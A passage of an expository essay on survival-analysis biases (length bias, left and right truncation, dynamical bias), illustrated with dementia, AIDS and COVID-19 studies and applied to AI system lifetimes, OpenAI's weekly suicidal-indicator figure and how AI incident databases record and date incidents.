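to the likelihood, which measures how well a proposed distribution fits the data. The first factor on the right is the density for ending at x given survival to a. The second is the density for finding a case of age a in the snapshot. The left-truncation method uses only the first factor.

The second factor can add a good deal. Lee and colleagues simulated survival trees, which sort patients into groups with different survival. In one setting with 400 patients, half of them censored, trees built on the assumption of constant incidence recovered the true groups in more than 80% of runs, compared with about 10% for trees that corrected only for left truncation.

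These estimators need special methods for cases still under way when the study ends. Asgharian and Wolfson warn against fitting a standard survival curve to the total durations. A case's total duration and its censoring time (the total time until it leaves observation) both include the time before entry, so cases with long durations also tend to have late censoring times. Standard methods assume that the two are unrelated, so an analyst can't fit the usual curve and then apply the 1/x weights.

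The assumption of constant incidence can be tested. If it holds, the survey date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a case's duration, so the time from onset to entry should have the same distribution as the time from entry to the end. Lee and colleagues compared the two in Korean lung cancer patients aged 65 or over who had advanced disease and received no treatment within four months of diagnosis. Of 11,060 patients diagnosed from 2013 to 2019, 1,032 were alive on 1 January 2020, and 645 of those died within the year. The two curves were almost indistinguishable, and a formal test found no significant evidence of changing incidence (p = 0.491). With only a year of follow-up, though, the test provided little information about longer survival.

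In a growing field, recent launches would make up more of the snapshot, and the time before entry would tend to be shorter than the time after it. An estimator that assumed constant incidence would then underestimate how long systems last. In further simulations by Lee and colleagues, trees that made this assumption still found the right groups more often than the alternative when incidence departed mildly from constant, but their survival predictions deteriorated when the departure was severe. The left-truncation method is the safer choice for AI systems. It can estimate duration soundly while launches grow, but dividing prevalence by that duration to get incidence still requires a steady state.

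### Dementia in Canada

The Canadian Study of Health and Aging let researchers use both methods on the same people. Of 14,026 randomly selected people aged 65 or over, 10,263 took part in the screening that began in 1991. Wolfson, Wolfson and colleagues (2001), in *A Reevaluation of the Duration of Survival after the Onset of Dementia*, report that clinicians diagnosed dementia in 1,132 of them. The researchers dated onset from the person's first visit to a doctor about memory problems. If that date was missing, they used the time when the problems first affected the person's life or, failing that, the reported duration of the problems.

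The researchers excluded 185 people with no date of onset and 124 with other or unclassified types of dementia. They also excluded two people as outliers because their reported onsets were more than 50 years before death. This left 821 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease or vascular dementia, of whom 180 were still alive by the second phase of the study in 1996.

These people account for the drop in median survival from 6.6 years to 3.3 after correction for left truncation. The 95% confidence intervals, 6.22 to 7.09 years before the correction and 2.66 to 4.00 after it, don't overlap. The uncorrected figure was within the range of earlier studies, so an unusual sample doesn't explain the low corrected figure.

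Later studies found medians between these two numbers. One followed 13,004 older people in England and Wales and found a median of 4.5 years among the 438 who developed dementia, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Another NEJM Clinician summary gives 4.8 years from diagnosis, based on 261 studies. Differences in age and in how researchers date onset make the comparison inexact, but the Canadian correction may have gone somewhat too far. Part of the reason could be that the Canadian study left out people without a date of onset. Among people with the three types of dementia it covered, those without a date were twice as likely to have mild dementia, so leaving them out may have removed some slowly progressing cases.

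Addona, Asgharian and Wolfson used the same 821 people to estimate incidence. Their estimator assumed constant incidence and gave a mean survival of about 4.75 years. They took the prevalence as 6.6%, adjusted for the age mix of the Canadian population. Dividing the prevalence by the mean survival gives 13.9 new cases per 1,000 person-years, with a confidence interval of 12.52 to 15.28. Using the prevalence odds instead would give about 14.9 per 1,000 years lived without dementia. Doubling the mean survival would have halved the estimated incidence.

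They also estimated incidence by age, using the 1991 census:

| Age at onset | Cases | Mean survival (years) | New cases per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–74 | 164 | 7.97 | 3.35 |
| 75–84 | 381 | 5.16 | 22.99 |
| 85 and over | 276 | 3.50 | 85.86 |

Weighted by the size of each age group, these rates average 16.8, well above 13.9. The study recruited extra people over 85, and the age-specific calculation did not adjust for this, so it probably overstates incidence in the oldest group.

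The study also estimated incidence more directly, by re-examining people in 1996 who had been free of dementia in 1991 and counting the new cases. The published rates for Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia add up to about 10.5 per 1,000 person-years. However, researchers could not reliably tell whether people who died between the two examinations had developed dementia first. Someone who fell ill in 1992 and died in 1995 could easily be missing from the count, so the direct estimate also under-represents short cases. Addona and colleagues consider their higher figure consistent with this undercount. That is reasonable, but nobody measured the size of the undercount, so the comparison is only a weak check.

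### OpenAI's weekly figure

Estimating incidence from a survey with no follow-up requires information about duration from another source. In 1991 the statistician Niels Keiding showed how to estimate incidence from such a survey, using assumptions or outside data about how death rates differ between people with and without the disease. Brinks and Landwehr (2015), in *A new relation between prevalence and incidence of a chronic disease*, extended this work and tested their method on simulated dementia data. No comparable outside data exist for most states that involve AI.

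OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts this to about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

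The 0.15% is a period prevalence with a window of one week. In a steady state, an episode overlaps a window of length w if it begins during the window or was already under way when the window opened. There are λw episodes of the first kind per user and λD of the second, where D is the mean duration. If episodes are rare enough that few users have two in the same window, the period prevalence is therefore

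λ(D + w)

When w is one week, λ is 0.15%/(D + 1) per week. OpenAI did not publish a duration, so every duration in this table is invented.

| Invented mean duration | New episodes per user-year | New episodes a year among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.8% | 55 million |
| 1 week | 3.9% | 31 million |
| 10 weeks | 0.7% | 5.7 million |
| 1 year | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The same weekly figure is therefore compatible with rates that differ more than fortyfold. Adding up 52 weekly figures, which would give 7.8%, counts an episode once for every week it touches. On average, a one-week episode touches two calendar weeks and a ten-week episode touches eleven. Mengesha and colleagues, who use the 0.15% to estimate a monthly number of conversations, acknowledge that conversations lasting more than a week may be counted several times.

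The calculation also treats an episode as visible throughout, but someone may have suicidal thoughts for months and mention them to ChatGPT in only a few of those weeks. The 0.15% is therefore some evidence of how often disclosures begin, but much weaker evidence of how often suicidal crises begin. Frequent users are also more likely to be active in any given week, so they count more in the figure than occasional users. Weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to Mengesha and colleagues, so a steady state is doubtful, particularly for long episodes.

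Detection errors matter a great deal for something this rare. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged 0.05% of users and the company did not correct for this, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives. OpenAI also warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter the numbers and that future figures may not be comparable. A rise from 0.15% to 0.20% could come from a new definition, longer episodes or more new episodes.

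These figures describe the state of users, many of whom may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. They are not rates of AI failure, meaning harmful or inadequate responses, which OpenAI measures separately. The company also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If attachment usually lasts longer than a suicidal episode, fewer users become attached each year than become suicidal, even though the weekly shares are equal.

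OpenAI could narrow the range by also publishing the share for a longer window. If episodes last one week, 0.15% in one week implies about 0.38% over four weeks. If they last ten weeks, the four-week share would be about 0.19%. Both figures would have to cover the same group of users, because people who open ChatGPT once a month would all be in the four-week total but mostly absent from the weekly one.

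## How growth changes the bias, from AIDS to COVID-19

The early AIDS epidemic was far from a steady state because HIV infections were rising quickly. Most people with the virus did not know they had it, so researchers usually learned of an infection only after it had led to AIDS, and then worked out when it had begun. Others infected on the same day who were still well did not appear in the data. The incubation period, the time from infection to AIDS, therefore looked much shorter than it was.

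This is right truncation. In *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991) studied it in AIDS incubation times and reporting lags. It also affects records of device recalls and of AI failures, including late incident reports. The AI examples below are invented, and in them a failure is a breakdown that makes the operator withdraw the system for good.

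### Running time backwards

Patients who caught HIV from a blood transfusion were especially useful to researchers because their infection dates were known. The *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software that accompanies a 2019 paper by Vakulenko-Lagun, Mandel and Betensky, describes a study of people who had developed AIDS after a transfusion by 30 June 1986. A patient infected in June 1985 was included only if AIDS developed within about a year, while a patient infected in January 1983 had three and a half years. Growth in infections strengthened this bias toward short incubation times, because many infections were recent and had little time to progress to AIDS before the cutoff.

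Lagakos, Barraj and De Gruttola published a solution in 1988, in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival Data, with Application to AIDS*. They measured time backwards from the cut-off date, so that diagnosis comes before infection. This turns right truncation into left truncation, which statisticians already knew how to handle.

Suppose an analyst collects every chatbot failure up to 31 December and finds six.

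| Chatbot | Months from launch to failure | Months from launch to 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 9 |
| F | 8 | 12 |

The analyst starts with the longest delay, eight months. Only D, E and F launched early enough for a failure at eight months to be in the data. One of the three took that long, so an estimated two thirds of failures within eight months come sooner. The next longest delay is five months. D and E both launched at least five months before the cut-off and failed within five months, and one of them took the full five. So an estimated half of failures within five months come sooner. The estimated share of failures within eight months that come in less than five is therefore 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. A simple count of the six records would give two thirds.

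These are shares of the failures that happen within eight months. The method can't show how many chatbots last longer, because none of those are in the data. The transfusion study had the same limit at three and a half years, and its results depend a good deal on an assumption about longer incubation periods that the data can't test. The *coxrt vignette* compares the rates at which two age groups developed AIDS. The estimated ratio is 3.2 if no incubation period exceeds the limit, 4.1 if 20% of those in the older group do, and about 7.7 if 55% do.

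Early estimates of the incubation period varied widely. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987), in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, cite a statistical estimate of 4.5 years on average, with wide confidence limits, and a rougher estimate of 15 years. Their own analysis gave a mean of 8.23 years for people who were 5 to 59 years old at infection, 5.50 for older patients and 1.97 for younger children. (Cox is the statistician who had worked on textile fibres.)

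*Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) used a different method and estimated a median of 9.8 years. Researchers knew a good deal about when HIV had spread through the city's gay community, so they could look for the incubation period that would explain the later diagnoses. The San Francisco and transfusion patients were different groups, but both results imply that most adults' incubation periods were too long to appear in three and a half years of data.

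### Snapshots under growth

Growth changes the weights in a snapshot too. Suppose operators are launching λ systems per month on the survey date, and launches have grown exponentially at rate r. Then u months before the survey, operators were launching λe^(−ru) systems per month. If launches double every year, r is (ln 2)/12, or about 0.058 per month.

A system with a total duration of x months is running on the survey date if it launched within the previous x months. Adding up the launches over that period gives λ(1 − e^(−rx))/r, so the weight of a duration of x in the snapshot is

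w(x) = (1 − e^(−rx))/r

When r is close to zero, e^(−rx) is close to 1 − rx and the weight is close to x, the same as for constant launches. As r rises, the weight increases less with duration. It can never exceed 1/r, which is 17.3 months if launches double every year. At that pace, a system that runs for ten years has a weight of 17.3 and one that runs for four years has a weight of 16.2, so the two are almost equally likely to be in the snapshot. The extra six years make little difference because they only matter for systems launched more than four years ago, and there are few of those.

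If systems launch at a constant rate, one that lasts 24 months is 12 times as likely to be in a snapshot as one that lasts 2 months. If the launch rate doubles every year, it is 6.9 times as likely, and if the rate doubles every three months, 2.7 times. Length bias is therefore weaker in a fast-growing field, though it never disappears.

The correction should therefore weight each completed duration by 1/w(x) instead of 1/x. An analyst who used 1/x while launches were doubling yearly would overcorrect. If half of all launches lasted 2 months and half lasted 24, the analyst would conclude that 64% lasted 2 months.

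### Looking back from failures

A record of failures needs a different calculation. Let f(τ) be the density of the time from launch to failure among all launches. Systems that fail now after τ months launched τ months ago, when operators were launching λe^(−rτ) systems per month. The density of delays among current failures is therefore

b(τ) = e^(−rτ) f(τ)/L

where L is the average of e^(−rτ) over all launches and makes the density add up to 1. Short delays are over-represented because they trace back to recent months, when there were more launches.

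Epidemiologists call f the forward distribution because it follows people onward from a first event, such as infection. They call b the backward distribution because it looks back from a second event, such as the first symptoms. The difference between the two is *dynamical bias*, or epidemic-phase bias. In *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers*, Park, Sun and colleagues (2020) show that the backward mean is always shorter than the forward mean during exponential growth. They found that earlier studies of COVID-19 in China outside Hubei province, which pooled intervals between cases without allowing for such effects, had underestimated the reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

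The size of the error is easy to calculate if the risk of failure is the same at every age. Delays then have an exponential distribution. If their true mean is m, then f(τ) is proportional to e^(−τ/m), and multiplying by e^(−rτ) gives e^(−(1/m + r)τ). This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of

1/(1/m + r) = m/(1 + rm)

Suppose systems last 12 months on average and launches double every year. Then rm is 0.693, and the systems that fail now have lasted 12/1.693, or 7.1 months on average. If launches double every three months, the average is 3.2 months. Two vendors with equally reliable products could therefore have very different failure records, and the one growing faster would look less reliable.

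The bias reverses in a shrinking field. *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology* uses the same formula for growing and declining epidemics, with a negative r for decline. If launches of the 12-month systems halved every year, the average delay among current failures would be 39 months, because most of those failures would come from systems launched when the market was larger.

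### The two types again

The two types of AI system introduced earlier show both biases. The fast type always fails after 2 months and the slow type after 24. The columns differ only in how fast launches grow, and each growth rate is assumed to have lasted for more than two years.

| | Constant launches | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow type's share of launches | 50% | 50% | 50% |
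| Slow type's share of the snapshot | 92% | 87% | 73% |
| Slow type's share of current failures | 50% | 22% | 0.6% |
| Average duration in the snapshot (months) | 22.3 | 21.2 | 18.0 |
| Average duration of systems failing now (months) | 13 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| This month's failures divided by this month's launches | 100% | 57% | 32% |
| Failures per system-month | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.107 |

Suppose operators now launch one fast system and one slow system per month, and launches double every year. The fast systems that fail this month launched two months ago, when operators were launching 0.89 of each type per month. The slow systems that fail this month launched two years ago, when the rate was 0.25 of each type per month. That makes 1.14 failures this month, 22% of them from slow systems. Dividing the 1.14 failures by this month's 2 launches gives 57%.

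The snapshot contains too many slow systems, which makes products seem to last longer than they do, while the failure record contains too few and makes products seem to fail sooner. Faster growth brings the snapshot closer to the true mix of launches but moves the failure record further from it. When launches double every three months, recent failures include very few slow systems, even though these make up half of all launches.

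Dividing failures by launches gives L, the average of e^(−rτ). This ratio equals the share of launches that eventually fail only if launches are constant. In the example, that share is 100%, but the ratio is 57% or 32%. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (2026) derives the same factor for epidemics. A fixed delay of d multiplies the number of observed events by e^(−rd) and leaves their growth rate unchanged. So if launches have doubled every year for a long time and product reliability has not changed, failures will double every year too.

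A change in growth can therefore look like a change in safety. Suppose launches have been doubling every year and then level off. Failures are 57% of launches at that moment, 75% a year later, and 100% after two years. The apparent failure rate rises by three quarters, although no product has become less reliable. If launches instead began to halve every year, failures would eventually be 256% of launches. The reverse error is probably more dangerous. When growth speeds up, the ratio falls, and a regulator might credit safety work for a drop caused only by the larger number of new systems.

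AIDS researchers used the ratio in the other direction. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, a review, describes back-calculation, a method from Brookmeyer and colleagues that estimates past infections from AIDS cases and the distribution of incubation periods. The estimate includes infections that have not yet led to a diagnosis, so assuming too short an incubation period makes it too low. In a simplified illustration, infections double every year and the risk of developing AIDS is constant after infection. There are then 1 + rm infections per AIDS case to date, where r is the exponential growth rate and m is the mean incubation period. A mean of 4.5 years gives a ratio of 4.1, and a mean of 8.23 years gives 6.7.

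Failures per system-month are less sensitive to growth. If the risk of failure is the same at every age, the rate is 1/m however fast launches grow, because failures and exposure change together. Growth matters when risk depends on age, as it does for this mix of types. The rate in the table hardly differs between constant launches and yearly doubling, but that is a coincidence of the chosen durations. When launches double every three months, the fast type makes up 27% of running systems, up from 8%, and the rate is 39% higher than with constant launches. Exposure data therefore improve on launch counts but don't entirely remove the effect of growth.

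### COVID-19

Right truncation became important again in January 2020, when governments needed to know how long to quarantine people who might have COVID-19. Vekaria, Overton and colleagues (2021), in *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients*, note that HIV researchers often allow for truncation but studies of acute outbreaks often ignore it. This may be because good data on a fast-moving outbreak tend to arrive only after it has ended, when the bias is small.

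Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020), in *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, studied 65 people who had travelled from Wuhan and then developed symptoms by 20 January. Each person's stay in Wuhan gave a range of possible infection dates. The researchers estimated that infections in the city were growing at 0.25 per day, doubling in less than three days. Many infections were therefore so recent that only people with short incubation periods could already have symptoms.

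| | Without correction | Corrected for right truncation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean incubation period | 3.49 days | 4.69 days |
| Share of cases with symptoms only after 14 days | 0.06% | 0.75% |
| Day by which 99% of cases have symptoms | 10 | 14 |

A quarantine based on the uncorrected data would have released people four days too early by the researchers' 99% standard. If incubation periods follow the corrected distribution and infections grow at 0.25 per day, the formula for b(τ) gives a mean of about 3.3 days among people falling ill at any one time, close to the 3.49 days in the uncorrected data.

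But the corrected figure may be somewhat too high. Arntzen, Fiocco and Geskus (2024), in *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure*, point out that the early studies of Wuhan travellers included only people who were well when they left. The data were therefore left-truncated too: they excluded anyone who fell ill in the city, so short incubation periods were under-represented. In simulations, ignoring this raised the estimated median by several days. Overton and colleagues also analysed 52 people who had caught the virus from a known source outside Wuhan, such as contact with an infected person. These data do not depend on a departure date, and they gave a mean of 4.84 days. This suggests that the error from left truncation was small, although the second group could have its own bias. People tend to remember recent exposures more precisely, so a study that requires a well-defined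 exposure may select short incubation periods.

*Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the means of 3.49 and 4.69 days to show why the correction matters. It also cites a result from *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* (Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues, 2024) that ignoring right truncation can lower the estimated mean by up to 50% when an epidemic grows fast and delays are relatively long. Under the formula m/(1 + rm), the mean falls by half when rm is 1. For AI systems that last a year on average with a constant risk of failure, this happens if launches double about every eight months.

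The error is much smaller when growth is slow. For the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 in Sierra Leone, Park and colleagues compared the delays from first symptoms to testing that analysts could have seen at the time with the delays in later data. Even in the period of fastest growth, the two means differed by only about half a day. The true delay changed more than that during the epidemic, from about 5 days early on to about 7 at its longest, perhaps because testing could not keep up with cases. The formulas above assume that f stays the same, which is doubtful for AI systems. If vendors start to withdraw faulty products sooner, the recorded delays will shorten for a reason unrelated to truncation.

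### Why two corrections are too many

Under exponential growth, right truncation and dynamical bias have the same effect on the data, though some early COVID-19 studies corrected for both. A record of every failure up to today can include a failure that occurred τ months after launch only if the system launched at least τ months ago. The total number of launches up to that point is λe^(−rτ)/r, so the density of delays in the whole record is proportional to e^(−rτ) f(τ), as it is for today's failures alone.

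An analyst can recover f in either of two ways:

- To correct for right truncation, the analyst starts from the launch date. A system that launched at time p can be in a record that closes at time T only if it fails within T − p. The density of its delay in the record is f(τ)/F(T − p), where F is the share of launches that fail within a given time. The analyst looks for the f that best fits all the cases on this basis.
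- To correct for dynamical bias, the analyst multiplies the observed density by e^(rτ) and rescales it to add up to 1. This requires an estimate of the growth rate.

Applying both corrections removes the same bias twice. For the systems with a true mean delay of 12 months and launches that double yearly, the recorded mean is 7.1 months. Either correction alone restores the 12 months. Multiplying the corrected density by e^(rτ) again would raise the mean to 39 months. If launches doubled every eight months, the second correction would give the longest delays so much weight that the mean would be infinite.

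Charniga and colleagues recommend the correction for right truncation where the data allow it. It does not need an estimate of growth, which is hard to get while the latest cases are still missing. In simulations by Park and colleagues, the growth-based correction worked well with the complete history of infections but less well with only the infections visible at the time. They still consider it useful when only a published backward distribution is available. The equivalence also fails in a shrinking epidemic. Few recent cases are then missing, so right truncation almost disappears, but a backward distribution is still biased, now towards long delays.

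A simpler remedy is to keep only launches old enough for nearly all their failures to have happened. This wastes data; if launches double every year, excluding the last two years would discard three quarters of them. The cut-off is also hard to choose without already knowing how long the delays between launch and failure are.

A list of launches is better than any of these corrections because it includes systems that have not yet failed, which standard survival methods can treat as right-censored. English hospitals had an equivalent list for COVID-19 because they recorded patients on admission. Vekaria and colleagues used data up to 26 May 2020 to estimate the average stay of patients who did not need intensive care. A survival model that included patients still in hospital gave 8.4 days, and a truncation correction that used only completed stays gave a similar 9.1. Incident reports on the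 OECD's framework don't allow even the truncation correction unless someone finds each system's launch date elsewhere.

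## What AI incident databases have recorded since 2018

AI incident databases rarely contain launch dates either. Their founders wanted companies to learn from one another's mistakes, so an entry usually describes what went wrong and who was harmed, but not how long the system had been running or how long the harm lasted. The events counted in this section are incidents, which each database defines differently.

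### How three databases find incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet in 2018. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), explains why he chose the word "incident". "Accident" and "failure" would have excluded intended harms, and "hazard" does not describe an event. AIID therefore includes scams in which a deepfake tool worked as designed. In those cases, the time from the tool's launch to the incident shows how soon criminals started using it, not how reliable it was.

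Anyone can submit reports to AIID, and human editors review each one. Mengesha and colleagues report that it held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. By then, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles they happen to have read, though some also run searches. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents by May 2024, so a change in a few people's habits could noticeably alter the count.

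The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones and decides whether to merge them. The process runs daily on news from one to four days earlier. Later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a lawsuit over an old harm can look like a new incident. The OECD adopted this method in November 2024 and is still applying it to older entries, which it had selected with earlier machine-learning techniques.

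By mid-2026 AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It had more than six times as many incidents as AIID, but many are duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and "composite narratives", which describe a general pattern instead of one event, three cases remained.

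The third database, AIAAIC, covers "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It had 905 entries on 5 May 2024, when AIID had 657. Its scope is wider, and Agarwal and Nene doubt that some of its entries, such as a controversy over Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator, would count as incidents elsewhere. AIAAIC records the year of a system's release, which would help with the corrections described earlier, but it shares only six fields with AIID, so the two are hard to combine.

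### What the MIT AI Incident Tracker adds

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies AIID's incidents but adds no new ones. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. A language model reads the reports and assigns each incident a type of risk, a cause and a risk level under the EU's AI Act. It also rates severity for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy. One label shows whether the risk arose before or after deployment, but not the date of deployment.

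The severity ratings are rough. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final consensus at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement was too low for this to show that the models are reliable.

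### AIID's rules for entries and dates

AIID's editorial rules determine what a count of its incidents means. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, published the current version on 1 October. It distinguishes four things:

- An *incident* is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part.
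- A *report* is a source document, such as a news article or court filing. One incident can have many reports.
- An *issue* is a possible harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected.
- A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harms.

If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident. Some incidents have no victims because they are near harms, such as a voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the target transfers the money. Editors can group repeated events as variants, but they may create new incidents if grouping would hide differences in who was involved or where the events happened. The number of incidents therefore depends partly on editors' judgment.

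Each incident has one date. Editors choose it in this order of preference:

1. the date of the harmful event
2. the date when harm first occurred, for an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a connected series
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the date of the first public report of harm
6. the publication date of the source that editors used to create the entry

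The same date field can contain the start of a harm, the day a lawyer filed a complaint or the day a newspaper ran a story. Suppose a chatbot harms someone in March 2024 and the family sues in January 2025. If the complaint gives the date of the harm, the incident is recorded under 2024, ten months before the lawsuit. If it doesn't, the incident may be recorded under 2025, with almost no apparent delay. Slow harms are hard to date, so they are probably the most likely to get a later date and to look promptly reported.

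An editor can add a note to explain a long gap between an incident and its entry, or to record a later development such as a correction. These notes are optional, so the lack of one doesn't show that the gap was short or that the operator never fixed the system.

AIID also publishes weekly exports, which it calls snapshots. In the terms used here, they are copies of a flow sample because they include incidents that ended years ago. An export stays fixed while the live record changes. Editors add incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). They also merge duplicate names for the same company, which can raise that company's count without any new incident. Two analysts using different exports could therefore get different counts even if both counted correctly.

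### Which durations the fields allow

An analyst can use these databases to study how late reports arrive, but can learn very little from them about how long systems or harms last.

| Duration | Can an analyst calculate it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident to first published report | Yes, in AIID | the incident date may be a lawsuit or publication date |
| Published report to submission | Yes, in AIID | contributors may find old articles years later |
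| Incident to database entry | Roughly, from submission dates or by comparing weekly exports | both of the problems above |
| Launch to incident | Not in AIID; only in whole years in AIAAIC | one product name can cover many versions |
| Start of harm to end of harm | No | no field for the end |
| Launch to withdrawal | No | no field for either date in AIID |

Whole years are too coarse a unit for products that may fail within months. If AIAAIC lists a release in 2023 and an incident in 2024, the two could be anywhere from a day to almost two years apart.

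Product names cause a further problem because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a system named in 2022 may be technically different from one with the same name in 2026. A chatbot might have been on the market for three years when a week-old version of it harmed someone. An analyst studying whether new versions are riskier would need the version's age.

Few incidents have a recorded response that might show when the harm ended. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 48 of 962 incidents in a March 2025 download of AIID had any report labelled as a response. Almost none of those reports were official statements from the developer or operator.

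*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems to trace each system's full life cycle. If the registries recorded launch dates, researchers could apply the truncation corrections to public-sector systems. Linking would help little with commercial chatbots, which seldom appear in such registries.

### One entry for a scandal, 41 for crashes

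A single AIID entry, Incident 101, covers the entire Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, families faced severe financial burdens, and the government eventually resigned.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to explain why some incidents are hard to date. The start could be when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm came into use, but that date is unclear. The end is also unclear, because the effects on a family continue long after an official withdraws an accusation. The paper cites the entry under 2018, which appears to be its incident date. A chart of incidents by year would count the whole scandal once, in 2018.

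Editors could instead have created an entry for each family. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the two approaches. Separate entries would show the scale of the harm, but each would need a documented account, and thousands of nearly identical entries could overwhelm the rest of the database.

Vehicle crashes usually get separate entries. Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, whereas the Dutch scandal is a single incident. A crash has a time, a place and often a police report, which makes it easy to separate from other crashes. But AIID's treatment is not entirely consistent. Investigators sometimes group crashes without enough detail to tell them apart, and one entry covers a US government investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents.

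AIM, by contrast, could overcount a long scandal. Its process tends to separate articles that appear more than four days apart, so each new hearing, resignation or court ruling could produce another entry. A harm that lasts for years may therefore count once in AIID and many times in AIM.

### Why slow harms go missing

Slow harms have trouble at each of the six stages in the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe.

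1. *Detection.* A crash is obvious, but a small bias in loan decisions may show up only in statistics.
2. *Attribution.* An applicant who is refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision.
3. *Recording.* Slow harms often leave little or no institutional record.
4. *Disclosure.* McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are often best placed to document failures but avoid doing so, because people who sue them could obtain the documents.
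5. *Capture.* AIID relies almost entirely on media reports in English, according to Richards and colleagues, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial events.
6. *Scope.* AIID's editors treat a study that shows a statistical disparity as an issue unless it identifies particular events.

The chances of passing each stage multiply, so moderate differences at each stage produce a large difference overall. In an invented example, an acute harm has an 80% chance of passing each of six stages, and a slow harm has a 50% chance. The acute harm then has a 26% chance of entering the database, and the slow harm has a 1.6% chance. Suppose also that 100 acute harms begin each month and last a day each, while 10 slow harms begin each month and last two years each. If these rates stay constant, the three ways of counting give very different results.

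| | Acute harms | Slow harms | Slow harms as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin each month | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Enter the database each month | 26 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| Under way on any given day | 3 | 240 | 99% |

A government that relied on the database would see almost only acute harms, although nearly everyone suffering on a given day would be suffering from a slow harm. The pass rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the last row does not depend on them.

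The example also assumes that a slow harm's chance of discovery doesn't grow with time. If each month of a slow harm instead brought a 2% chance that someone would add it to the database, a two-month harm would have a 4% chance of entering and a two-year harm would have a 38% chance. The slow harms in the database would then be length-biased, even if slow harms as a group were still under-represented.

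The databases do record some slow harms. Mengesha and colleagues give algorithmic bias cases that reach court, and harms that academic surveys uncover, a moderate chance of being recorded. The Dutch scandal was more likely to be recorded because it brought down a government.

### Incidents, reports or people

An analyst has to decide how much weight to give each case in a database. The invented database below contains three kinds of harm.

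| | Incidents | Reports | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle crashes | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| Deepfakes in schools | 10 | 200 | 300 |
| A faulty benefits algorithm | 1 | 40 | 10,000 |

Crashes account for the most incidents, deepfakes for the most reports, and the benefits algorithm for the most people affected. A carmaker looking for repeated technical faults could reasonably count incidents, while a ministry budgeting for compensation needs to count people.

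Reports are the hardest of the three to interpret. The incidents that Richards and colleagues studied had between 1 and 58 reports each, averaging about five. These counts are a poor measure of media attention because a single contributor often supplies most of an incident's reports. One contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

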